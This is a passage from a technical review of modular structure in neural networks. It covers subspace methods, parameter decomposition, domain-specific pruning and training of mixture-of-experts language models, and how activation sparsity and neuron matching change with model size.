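A change of basis reveals a double dissociation in the tanh networks, although they appear to have no modules if one examines only their neurons. The unit-level score of 0.00 comes from ranking neurons by how much their activity varies in each task. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised it only to 0.08.

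The softplus networks are probably more comparable to feed-forward layers than the tanh networks are, because both use activation functions that resemble ReLU more than tanh. Functions in the softplus networks were already quite separable at the unit level, so a search over feed-forward neurons may miss less than the tanh result suggests.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

For language models, Saha and colleagues had no task outputs to train on, so they used sets of related sentences. They took 3,900 sentences and paired each with a paraphrase and with a sentence that has the same grammatical structure but different words. The loss for the meaning block is

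−average of log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / sum over x⁻ of exp(sim(x, x⁻)/τ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two sentences within the block, x⁺ is the paraphrase of x, x⁻ runs over the sentences compared with x, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when paraphrases are close together and other sentences are far apart. The syntax block uses the same loss, but x⁺ is the structural match of x.

They applied this to the second-to-last layer of three models, averaging the activations over all tokens in a sentence. They then tested whether each block retrieved the right kind of match on 627 new sentences. The syntax score is the syntax block's accuracy at finding structural matches minus the meaning block's accuracy at the same task, divided by the syntax block's accuracy. A score of 0.94 means that the meaning block found structural matches only 6% as often as the syntax block did. The meaning score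 is calculated the same way for matches in meaning, with the two blocks swapped. The table shows both scores when only the nearest neighbour counts.

| Model | Score | Permutation | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 160M | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
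| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

This is much weaker evidence than the recurrent networks provide. According to the paper's abstract, syntax and semantics dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the language-model experiments measured only retrieval, and the discussion lists behavioural tests as future work. Retrieval can show that a block contains information without showing that the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction in the activity predicted the strength of the motion with an R² of 0.77, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

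The blocks may also have learned something simpler than syntax and meaning, such as which words a sentence contains. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words. They report that structural matches rarely have the same token in the same position, but this doesn't rule out shared words, because averaging over a sentence discards position. In their example of structural matches, every sentence contains "through", "their" and "when". A block that tracked such function words would score well without representing grammar.

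The poor permutation scores are also weak evidence about feed-forward neurons, because the units in this test appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates have no special status, so there was little reason to expect them to specialize.

### Subspaces that change the answer

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) provides causal evidence for separate subspaces in language models. Its method learns a rotation of the residual stream without specifying any functions. The method divides the rotated coordinates into blocks and adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies close to its nearest neighbour. It merges two blocks if they still carry too much information about each other.

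Researchers tested the learned rotation in GPT-2 small on five pieces of information that known circuits use, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced one block of coordinates at a time with its value from a different prompt and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 1. The average was 0.71 for the learned rotation and 0.21 for both the original coordinates and a random rotation. The 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic because they chose the method's settings using these same tests, but the gap is large.

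Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the field of his prize. The model could copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics". In one layer with 1,536 dimensions, a 256-dimensional block affected recall but not copying, while a 64-dimensional block was important for copying. This is close to a double dissociation, although they caution that the full circuits are unknown.

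In GPT-2 small, these blocks separately held the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic, rather than different domains. Huang and Hahn's explanation is that features that never occur together can share a subspace, whereas features that vary independently need separate ones. By that reasoning, "this is code" and "this is law" would probably share the topic block, so dividing the stream into subspaces would not separate code from law.

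### Could a flexible map separate anything?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some non-linear map will match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. They also trained such maps on Pythia models, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The maps had to find a part of the model's activity that encodes the order of the names, so that swapping that part between prompts changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The non-linear maps succeeded almost perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

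Restricting Q to linear maps therefore provides some protection, but how much is disputed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar debate in neuroscience, where some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive. An invertible matrix can always separate two functions at the next step of a network if that step reads them along non-parallel directions. The bound on the condition number excludes only nearly parallel directions.

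Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the recurrent networks:

- Random matrices that stretch space by the same amounts as the learned ones gave an average index of 0.0009 on motion and colour, compared with 0.26 for the learned matrices.
- Matrices trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01.
- Pairs of tasks that share a core computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

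These controls make it unlikely that the method creates dissociations where none exist. In an image model, shuffling the labels also reduced the separation to chance. But Saha and colleagues report no such controls for the language models, and none of their experiments include an untrained network. An untrained baseline matters most for the retrieval test, since random weights preserve a lot of information about which words a sentence contains.

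### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to divide the weights themselves into parts that need not line up with neurons or heads. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered known mechanisms in toy models this way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

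W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. A neuron's input weights are one such part and write only to that neuron, but the learned parts can write to any mixture of neurons or attention heads.

A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, switching the part off, partly or completely, should do no harm in any combination with other unneeded parts. Without this requirement, two parts that cancel each other could both look unnecessary, because removing them together does no harm. Training tests random combinations and adversarial ones chosen to do as much damage as possible.

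This resulted in about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Based on their sizes, those 205 parts contain less than 3% as many numbers as the model has weights outside its embeddings. The table shows how well the model predicts text under different conditions. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of training |
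|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an estimate above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Running only the needed parts lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth, and the model still writes recognizable text. This tests sufficiency on the whole model, which few of the ablation studies attempt. But the decomposition is fragile. After a 20-step search for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, above the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues counted as a substantial change. After 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition is not robust at that point.

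The parts do seem to reflect something about the model, since the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number allowed from half to four times the original number. Transcoders, by contrast, used more dictionary entries as their dictionaries grew. The parts can also span several attention heads. Ablating one part of the query matrix in the second layer sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. A graph with heads as its nodes, like Wang's, would divide this function among those heads.

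Most of the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues describe are far narrower than a domain. One responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Bushnaq and colleagues offer a way to cluster parts into larger components but rarely use it, so it is unknown whether the parts would group by domain.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated functions much more coarsely in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They ordered components of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction, and removed those with low curvature. This consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall but spared general logical reasoning and the ability to look up facts in a supplied text. The result is only half of a double dissociation, because they did not identify weights whose removal would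 harm reasoning and spare recall.

### Why feed-forward layers resist rotation

A partition along neurons can fail where a change of basis would succeed, as it did in the tanh networks. The surrounding weights can absorb a rotation of the residual stream, but the activation function prevents this for feed-forward neurons. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) defines the matrices A that can pass through an activation function σ, meaning that some invertible matrix B satisfies

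σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) reports that, for a broad class of activation functions, any linear change of axes that preserves a layer's computation only reorders and rescales the neurons. A rotation that mixes neurons changes the computation. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

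Researchers can still rotate the activations after the activation function has been applied, which is enough to study or remove a function. But computing a block that mixes all the neurons requires running all of them first, so it saves none of the work in the layer's first half. Neurons therefore remain the natural units to skip when running only part of a feed-forward layer, even when they are poor units for explaining what the layer does. Parameter decomposition avoids the rotation problem by splitting the matrices on either side of the activation function and leaving the activation function unchanged. The resulting parts don't have to follow neuron boundaries, but if a part writes to many neurons, the model still has to evaluate all of them.

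## Training experiments that make experts separable

The most direct way to find out whether a domain has its own part of an MoE model is to delete every expert outside that part and test what the model can still do. Engineers also have reason to delete experts to save memory, because all of them have to be in memory even though each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 750 gigabytes even in a compact 8-bit format.

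### Keeping only the experts a domain uses

DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer for its router to choose from. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, cut this number to 128 or 64. They gave the model 25 problems from a domain, recorded its answers, and scored each expert by

score = sum over tokens of g × ‖e‖ × (1 − s)

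Here g is the weight the router gives the expert, e is the expert's output, and s is the cosine similarity between the token's vector before and after the layer's experts add their outputs. The last factor makes tokens count more when the experts change their vectors a lot. Dong and colleagues kept the highest-scoring experts in each layer without retraining the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with half the experts kept.

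| Domain used to choose the experts | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| All target domains together | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 91.2 |

The model keeps nearly all its accuracy in the domain used to choose the experts and loses a lot in most others. But the last row shows that a single set of 128 experts works almost as well for all four domains. Many experts can evidently be removed without much effect on any of these tests, so the model's accuracy in mathematics with half its experts is weak evidence that those experts specialize in mathematics.

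Keeping only 64 experts lowered R1's average over eight benchmarks from 67.2 to 45.2, even with experts chosen separately for each domain. The average for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't produce long chains of reasoning, fell only from 54.1 to 49.2. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning may preserve R1's knowledge of a domain but damage its ability to write long answers.

The reverse experiment removed only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain but not for the other two.

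| Experts removed | Change in mathematics | Change in coding | Change in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | −9.8 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| Coding only | +1.6 | −6.6 | +0.8 |
| Science only | +2.3 | −2.3 | −11.8 |

This is a double dissociation for every pair of domains, in a model that nobody trained to have separable domains. The individual numbers are noisy, since the mathematics test has only 30 problems, but accuracy in each domain falls most when its own experts are removed. R1 still solves 67% of the mathematics problems without its mathematics specialists, so most of its mathematical ability must lie in experts that also rank highly for coding or science, or in the parts of the model that process all text.

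The choice of experts also depends on the kind of text as well as its subject. When Dong and colleagues chose experts using R1's own worked solutions, the halved model solved 79.2% of the mathematics problems. It solved 66.0% when they used the problems without the solutions, 29.3% when they used mathematical text of the kind found in pretraining data, and none when they used general web text. "Mathematics experts" is therefore too broad a name for a group that works on competition problems. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect of format at the level of neurons.

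Smaller models show the same pattern. *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B. With experts chosen on mathematical text, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 89.8%, compared with 89.1% for the full model. With experts chosen on code, accuracy on a programming test fell from 93.3% to 89.6%. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) halved OLMoE using GSM8K problems. The model's GSM8K score fell only from 45.5 to 44.3, but its multiple-choice average fell from 66.8 to 54.0. In *MoNE* (2025), the instruction-tuned OLMoE scored 67.6 on a mathematics test before pruning, 67.5 after pruning based on problems matching the test, and 8.0 after pruning based on general text. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) concludes that removing whole experts barely lowers performance if the same domain is used for choosing and testing, but ruins a model that has to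 cover every domain.

The experts selected for removal depend substantially, but not entirely, on the text used to select them. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, switching to text from another domain replaced 34.8% of the experts removed from OLMoE, while using a second sample of general text replaced 6.4%. If the selections for two domains were unrelated, about 50% would change.

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, report a partial exception for gpt-oss-20b. For making a smaller general model, varied text resembling pretraining data worked at least as well as text resembling the tests. Choosing experts using only English text also preserved performance in seven languages. This is surprising because Chen and colleagues found language-specific experts in Qwen3. One possible reason is that gpt-oss-20b has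 only 32 experts per layer, so each may have to handle several languages.

### Choosing experts for a whole document

The pruning studies take the experts as they find them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tried to make them separable during training, without labelling any text by domain. Their method relies on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. For each training document, it works as follows:

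1. The router calculates a share for every expert at every token, as in an ordinary MoE model.
2. The method averages these shares over the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages into a pool.
3. It sets the shares of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. Each token uses its highest-ranked experts from the pool.

Different documents can have different pools, so the model as a whole still uses all its experts. Pool size varies randomly between documents, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose from (one further expert is always on). An average pool therefore contains about half the experts, which is a fairly mild restriction.

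Varying the pool size during training improved accuracy on the MMLU exam, especially when the model used all its experts. With the size fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all of them, because it had adapted to pools of one size. With random sizes, it scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

The pool depends on the whole document, including text after the current token, so the model can't compute it while generating text. To use only part of EMO, one instead selects experts beforehand, based on a few examples from the domain, and discards the rest.

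The main model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. The table gives EMO's accuracy after the experts were removed, with no further training. The last column shows results for a model that began as a standard MoE and used document pools only in the final 50 billion tokens.

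| Experts kept | Share kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, pools only in final phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100% | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 50% | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 25% | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 6.25% | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

The standard model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and 15 points with 16. It scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a 15-point loss leaves it barely above the 25% expected from guessing. EMO's drops are also somewhat larger than they look when compared with its margin over guessing. Going from 128 experts to 16 lowers its score by 2.9 points, about a sixth of that margin.

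Using document pools only in the final phase of training recovered much of the benefit. With 32 experts, a model trained this way scored 38.8%, compared with roughly 32% for the standard model and 41.4% for EMO. Developers may therefore be able to make an existing MoE model more separable with about 5% more training.

Wang and colleagues say that the full EMO model matches the standard one, but EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five groups of tests and slightly higher only on MMLU. EMO also scored lower than the standard model on the same four groups in a shorter run with 130 billion tokens. With one run of each model, chance could explain any single difference, but the agreement between the two training lengths suggests that EMO does perform slightly worse.

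The reported averages also leave out the exams' "other" category, a mixture of subjects that don't fit elsewhere. Small sets of EMO's experts did worse on that category than models of the same size trained from scratch, but did as well or better on specific domains. One would expect this if the experts hold domain-specific abilities, but it means a small set is a poor substitute for a small general model.

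To see what the groups represent, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and clustered the tokens by how the router handled them. The standard model's clusters contained prepositions, proper names or forms of "to be", while EMO's matched subjects such as health, news reporting, US politics, and film and music reviews. Part of this follows from the method, which makes tokens in the same document share experts. But different documents on the same subject also came to use similar experts, which the training did not require. Across 24 kinds of web text, the similarity in expert use was above 0.6 for most pairs in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers.

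These experiments show that a small group of experts can be enough for a domain, but not that the domain needs that group. Wang and colleagues propose switching off groups that hold adult content or dangerous biomedical knowledge. Unlike Dong and colleagues, they don't report testing a model after removing a domain's experts. If other experts hold the same knowledge, switching off one group would give little protection.

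One experiment tested whether a group of experts can be updated separately. A set of 32 experts was fine-tuned and put back into the full model. The full model then did better than before, though not as well as the 32 experts alone.

### Does ordinary training already do this?

According to the EMO study, standard MoE models don't support the use of small expert subsets, and its own comparison model clearly doesn't. But DeepSeek-V3, which was trained without document pools, kept 91% of its average score with a quarter of its experts. The method of choosing experts is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Wang and colleagues applied Dong and colleagues' scoring to their standard model, it helped with larger subsets but did not prevent a steep drop with smaller ones.

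The models differ in size, number of experts and training, and the tests differ too, so the cause is unclear. The comparison does show that one 14-billion-parameter model isn't representative of all standard MoE models. EMO establishes that, for a given architecture and dataset, document pools make small groups of experts far more usable. ModuleFormer, a 2023 attempt at the same goal, used a training objective based on the mutual information between tokens and experts, but in EMO's reproduction it was no better than a standard MoE.

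### How load balancing can work against specialization

One obstacle to separable experts is the loss term that developers add to keep all experts busy. In its usual form, with n experts, it is

balancing loss = n × sum over experts of (fᵢ × Pᵢ)

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average share the router gives that expert. The fractions fᵢ come from counting, so they have no gradient. Training can lower the loss only by reducing Pᵢ, and it does this most strongly for the busiest experts.

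The effect of the load-balancing loss depends on which tokens it is computed over. Suppose a model sends each token to one of two experts, and a batch holds a code document and a French document of equal length. The router sends all the code to the first expert and all the French to the second, each with probability close to 1. Over the whole batch, each expert gets half the tokens, and the loss is 2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1, the same as if the router had mixed everything evenly. If the loss is computed separately for each document, it is close to 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2, the highest possible value. Training would then push the router to split each document between the experts, even though their workloads were already equal.

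This happens in practice because large training runs divide each batch among many processors. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026), Qiu and others pointed out in 2025 that many public training frameworks balance only the tokens on one device by default, which may come from a single sequence. Qiu and others instead combined each expert's token counts from all devices, so that experts need to receive equal shares only over the global batch. DeepSeek had reported better results from adjusting a bias for each expert instead of adding a loss term, but Qiu and others found that the two techniques performed equally well when they balanced over the same tokens.

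EMO needs the global version, since its document pools and local balancing pull in opposite directions. Training was unstable when the researchers balanced locally.

DeepSeek also made the experts smaller and more numerous, and kept one or more shared experts always active. In principle, the shared experts can handle what all text requires, leaving the others free to specialize. The evidence that this makes experts more separable is weak. In EMO's trials with a fixed pool of 32, adding a shared expert raised MMLU accuracy from 31.9% to 33.6% with all experts present, but lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points with 8 to 64 experts present.

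*Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with the same arrangement of experts, Moonlight-16B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each layer has two shared experts and 64 others, and each token uses six of the 64. Switching from mathematics to code shifts about 19% of the routing in Moonlight but only 4% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so shared and fine-grained experts are not enough to produce domain-specific routing. The models' routers use different scoring rules, which Lee and colleagues mention as a possible cause but did not test separately.

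### A test with known domains

Normally nobody knows the ideal routing, so it is hard to judge how well a router has specialized. Falke and colleagues built a test where the domains are known. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The models had one layer with 32 experts, and each token used four, so every language could have four experts to itself.

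They then built a reference router that enforces this division. Applying it to every token gave worse predictions than letting the router learn freely. The best results came from assigning about half the tokens to their language's experts and leaving the rest, such as digits and punctuation, to the learned router. This mixture beat every learned router they tried. Even for languages in different scripts, which are about as separate as domains of text can be, a partial division with some shared processing works better than a complete one.

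For each expert, Falke and colleagues measured the largest share of its language-specific tokens that came from one language. They averaged this share over all experts, calling the result routing purity, and also measured how evenly the experts were used. Across 98 configurations, balancing over a single sequence raised purity only when experts were used less evenly. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed both higher purity and more even use, and gave better predictions. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less.

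One exception involved training systems that limit how many tokens an expert can accept at once and skip the excess. With a strict limit, specialization fell and strong local balancing was again the best choice, because specialized experts receive uneven loads within any small batch.

Falke and colleagues repeated the comparison of batch sizes in models with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Balancing over 64 sequences gave lower loss than balancing over 16 or 4, with the largest improvements on specialized text such as mathematics and scientific papers. The experts were equally busy in each case. Better specialization could plausibly explain the lower loss, but they could not calculate purity because ordinary text has no reference routing.

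The small test also doesn't settle the harder question about subjects. Most of the languages have their own scripts, so a router that used only token identity could score well on purity.

### What further training does to the groups

Developers usually train a model further on instructions and solved problems before releasing it. If this changes which experts are used together, a partition of the original model may no longer fit the released one. Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Moonlight on 20,000 mathematics examples. They linked experts that the router often chose for the same token, kept the strongest 10% of links in each layer, and used the Louvain algorithm to find communities. They then compared the communities from before and after training, using a score that is 1 for identical partitions and 0 for unrelated ones.

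| Training method | Experts per token that stayed the same | Agreement between communities | Mathematics score | Score on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load balancing | 46.9% | 0.575 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Load balancing added again | 42.0% | 0.554 | 31.9 | 15.0 |
| Router guided towards its original choices | 48.5% | 0.631 | 45.8 | 19.5 |

The last method, Router Prior Bias, adds a bonus during training to the experts that the original router preferred for each example. Even then, more than half of a token's experts changed, so one should identify a domain's experts again after fine-tuning. The remaining overlap is still far above the roughly 9% expected between two unrelated choices of six experts out of 64.

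The communities seem more stable than the individual choices, but most of their agreement probably comes from some experts being used more often than others. Lee and colleagues generated random graphs that preserved how often each expert was used but removed any tendency for particular experts to be paired. Agreement in these graphs was only 0.04 to 0.09 lower than in the real ones.

Preserving the communities doesn't explain the better scores either. When the researchers forced every token in a question or answer to use the same six experts, based on the original router's preferences, agreement rose slightly, to 0.634, but the average over nine tests fell to 24.1, compared with 28.4 for gentle guidance. When they also shuffled the experts across communities, agreement rose to 0.642 and the average fell to 3.6, so a high agreement score doesn't guarantee that the groups still work.

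Lee and colleagues found that gentle guidance still worked after they shuffled the experts within each community, with the average falling only from 28.3 to 27.2. They conclude that the guidance needs to identify the right community but not the right expert. They don't report a test with experts shuffled across communities. If gentle guidance also worked in that test, its benefit would depend little on the communities.

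The evidence that adding load balancing again hurts performance is stronger than the evidence that guiding the router helps. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding load balancing again gave the lowest average scores in both mathematics and coding, although the coding difference was within the noise. Guiding the router was not clearly better than leaving it alone in that model, so the large gains in Moonlight may not be typical.

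### Rewarding modularity in dense models

A dense model has no router, so training for modularity has to act on its weights. Soligo and colleagues did this by penalizing long connections, and Filan and colleagues did it by pruning, but both worked with networks much smaller and simpler than a language model. Their results can't show how much accuracy a dense language model would lose if it were trained to have parts as usable as EMO's.

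## How modular structure changes with model size

EMO shows that training can make groups of experts separable in a model with 14 billion parameters. Whether size alone makes a model easier or harder to divide is a different question, and studies that bear on it measure three different quantities:

- Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive, or nearly so, on a given token.
- Selectivity is how narrow a range of inputs or outputs a single neuron deals with.
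- Separability is how well one can remove a group of neurons, heads or experts, or run it alone, without losing functions that should be unaffected.

Only separability is directly relevant to partitioning. Suppose a layer grows from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons while the number active on each token grows from 50 to 100. Sparsity rises from 95% to 99%, but if every token uses a different mixture of neurons from all over the layer, the model still needs every block to process legal text. Selectivity isn't enough either, since a neuron that fires only on commas is highly selective but active in every domain.

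### Activation sparsity

The early evidence came from T5, which uses ReLU. In their MoEfication work, Zhang and colleagues compared four T5 sizes, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest, T5-XLarge, 80% of inputs activated fewer than 3% of the neurons, compared with about 60% of inputs in T5-Small. T5-XLarge kept nearly 98% of its accuracy on two tasks with a tenth of its neurons, whereas T5-Small needed 30% to 40%. An untrained network has about half its neurons active, so training produces the sparsity. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 study by Li and others that also found T5 models becoming sparser with size, depth and width.

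A model's sparsity seems to depend more on its size than on its ability. Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of T5-Small to imitate T5-Large, which raised its score on exam questions from 44.7 to 50.6 but left its sparsity close to the ordinary T5-Small's.

However, the T5 models also differ in shape. T5-Large and T5-XLarge have the same number of layers and equally wide residual streams, but T5-XLarge has 16,384 neurons per layer instead of 4,096. A larger model can also have more active neurons even if a smaller share of them is active, since 3% of a layer is about 61 neurons in T5-Small and 492 in T5-XLarge.

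Luo and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar ratios of width to depth, using either ReLU or SiLU (another name for Swish) in gated layers. To treat both functions alike, they dropped the neurons that wrote the shortest vectors and raised the cutoff until perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1% higher. The share of neurons left is the activation ratio A. It depends on the amount of training text D:

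ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c / D^α

The constants b, c and α are fitted separately for each model. Training on more text therefore makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models less sparse, until each approaches its limit A₀. This limit hardly depends on model size. Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, it rose by 1.7 percentage points for ReLU models and fell by 2.7 points for SiLU models. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters had a limit of 6.5%, close to those of the smaller models.

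*ProSparse* (2024) reports similarly little change with size in Llama 2. After the models were switched to ReLU and trained further with a penalty on activity, 89.3% of activations were zero in the 7-billion-parameter model and 88.8% in the 13-billion-parameter one. This is weaker evidence about size, because the penalty partly determines the sparsity.

The SiLU curve can also make larger models look sparser than they would be after more training. Luo and colleagues found that larger models approach their limits more slowly. If all the models in a family train on the same amount of text, the largest will be furthest below its limit and will look sparsest, even if every model has the same limit.

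Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested released models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, all of which use gated layers. In each activation vector, they kept the largest values that together made up a fraction p of the total (ignoring signs) and set the rest to zero. They varied p to find each model's critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which it kept at least 99% of its accuracy. Critical sparsity tended to increase with model size, but size alone did not determine it. For example, the instruction-tuned versions of the larger Gemma 3 models tolerated more sparsity than the original versions of the same size.

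The trend seen in T5 partly holds after the change of activation function, but it's unclear how much is due to size. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where they were more accurate. Larger models are usually more accurate, so they may just have more room for error before their answers change. Activity in larger models also spread over fewer directions relative to layer width, a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. But this was measured on a single set of common-sense questions, whose limited variety could restrict the number of directions regardless of layer width.

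Greater sparsity can also make a partition look better than it is. If 5% of a layer's neurons are active and the layer is divided into random groups of 32, about 19% of the groups will contain no active neurons, so skipping them won't change the layer's output. If only 1% are active, about 72% of the groups can be skipped. A larger and sparser model could therefore run on a smaller share of its experts without having any modules. Zhang and colleagues compared their groups with random ones only in T5-Large, so their results for other sizes could reflect greater sparsity rather than better grouping.

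Luo and colleagues found that the distribution of firing frequencies across neurons was similar at every model size, and that most tokens activated a similar share of neurons. They infer that neurons probably specialize in similar ways at different sizes. But a layer with cleanly separated groups can have the same firing frequencies as a layer with no groups, so these data don't test that inference.

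### Neurons that recur across models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of single neurons and model size. Dravid and colleagues counted how many neurons in one model have a counterpart in another, independently trained model. They gave two models from different families the same text, about 10 million tokens, and calculated the correlation between the activity of every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They call two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model.

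The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size and fitted the formula

number of Rosetta neurons = c × N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models had from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons rises by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10.5, while their share of all neurons falls to 10.5/50, or about a fifth of what it was. An exponent of 0.5 would reduce the share to 14% of its original value, and an exponent of 0.7 would reduce it to 31%.

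Several checks suggest that these matches are real. Untrained networks produced very few, and the number did not grow systematically with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions for one model in each pair, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. They found more matches when they accepted any of several nearest neighbours, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. The number of matches also grew more slowly than N when they required a neuron to have counterparts in two other families, and exponents for vision models fell in the same 0.5 to 0.7 range.

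The formula fits the data with an R² of around 0.99, but some of the curves have only three points, so the high R² is weaker evidence than it seems. Matching also gets harder as models grow, because a neuron's true counterpart has to score higher than more candidates. The checks with untrained networks and shuffled text rule out many false matches, but they don't measure how many real matches the method misses. If it misses more of them in larger models, the true exponent is higher. The results under the relaxed rule ease this concern somewhat.

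### Why their number might grow slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which features compete for a limited budget. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each one helps prediction, and assume that importance falls with rank r:

w(r) ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Each feature also has an isolation score s(r). This is the variance the feature contributes to its cleanest neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. A score of 9 means that the feature accounts for 90% of the neuron's variance. A network with N neurons then chooses the scores that maximize

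sum over features of w(r) × log(1 + s(r))

while keeping the sum of the scores at or below κN, where κ is a fixed budget per neuron. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than further cleaning one that is already clean.

In the best allocation, a little extra budget must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. This means that w(r)/(1 + s(r)) has the same value for all of them. If r₀ is the rank at which the score reaches zero, it follows that

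s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to r₀, while all later features stay mixed together. Adding up these scores gives a total that grows roughly as r₀^β. The total has to equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed score grows at the same rate. If Rosetta neurons are the ones that isolate a feature well enough, their number also grows as N^(1/β).

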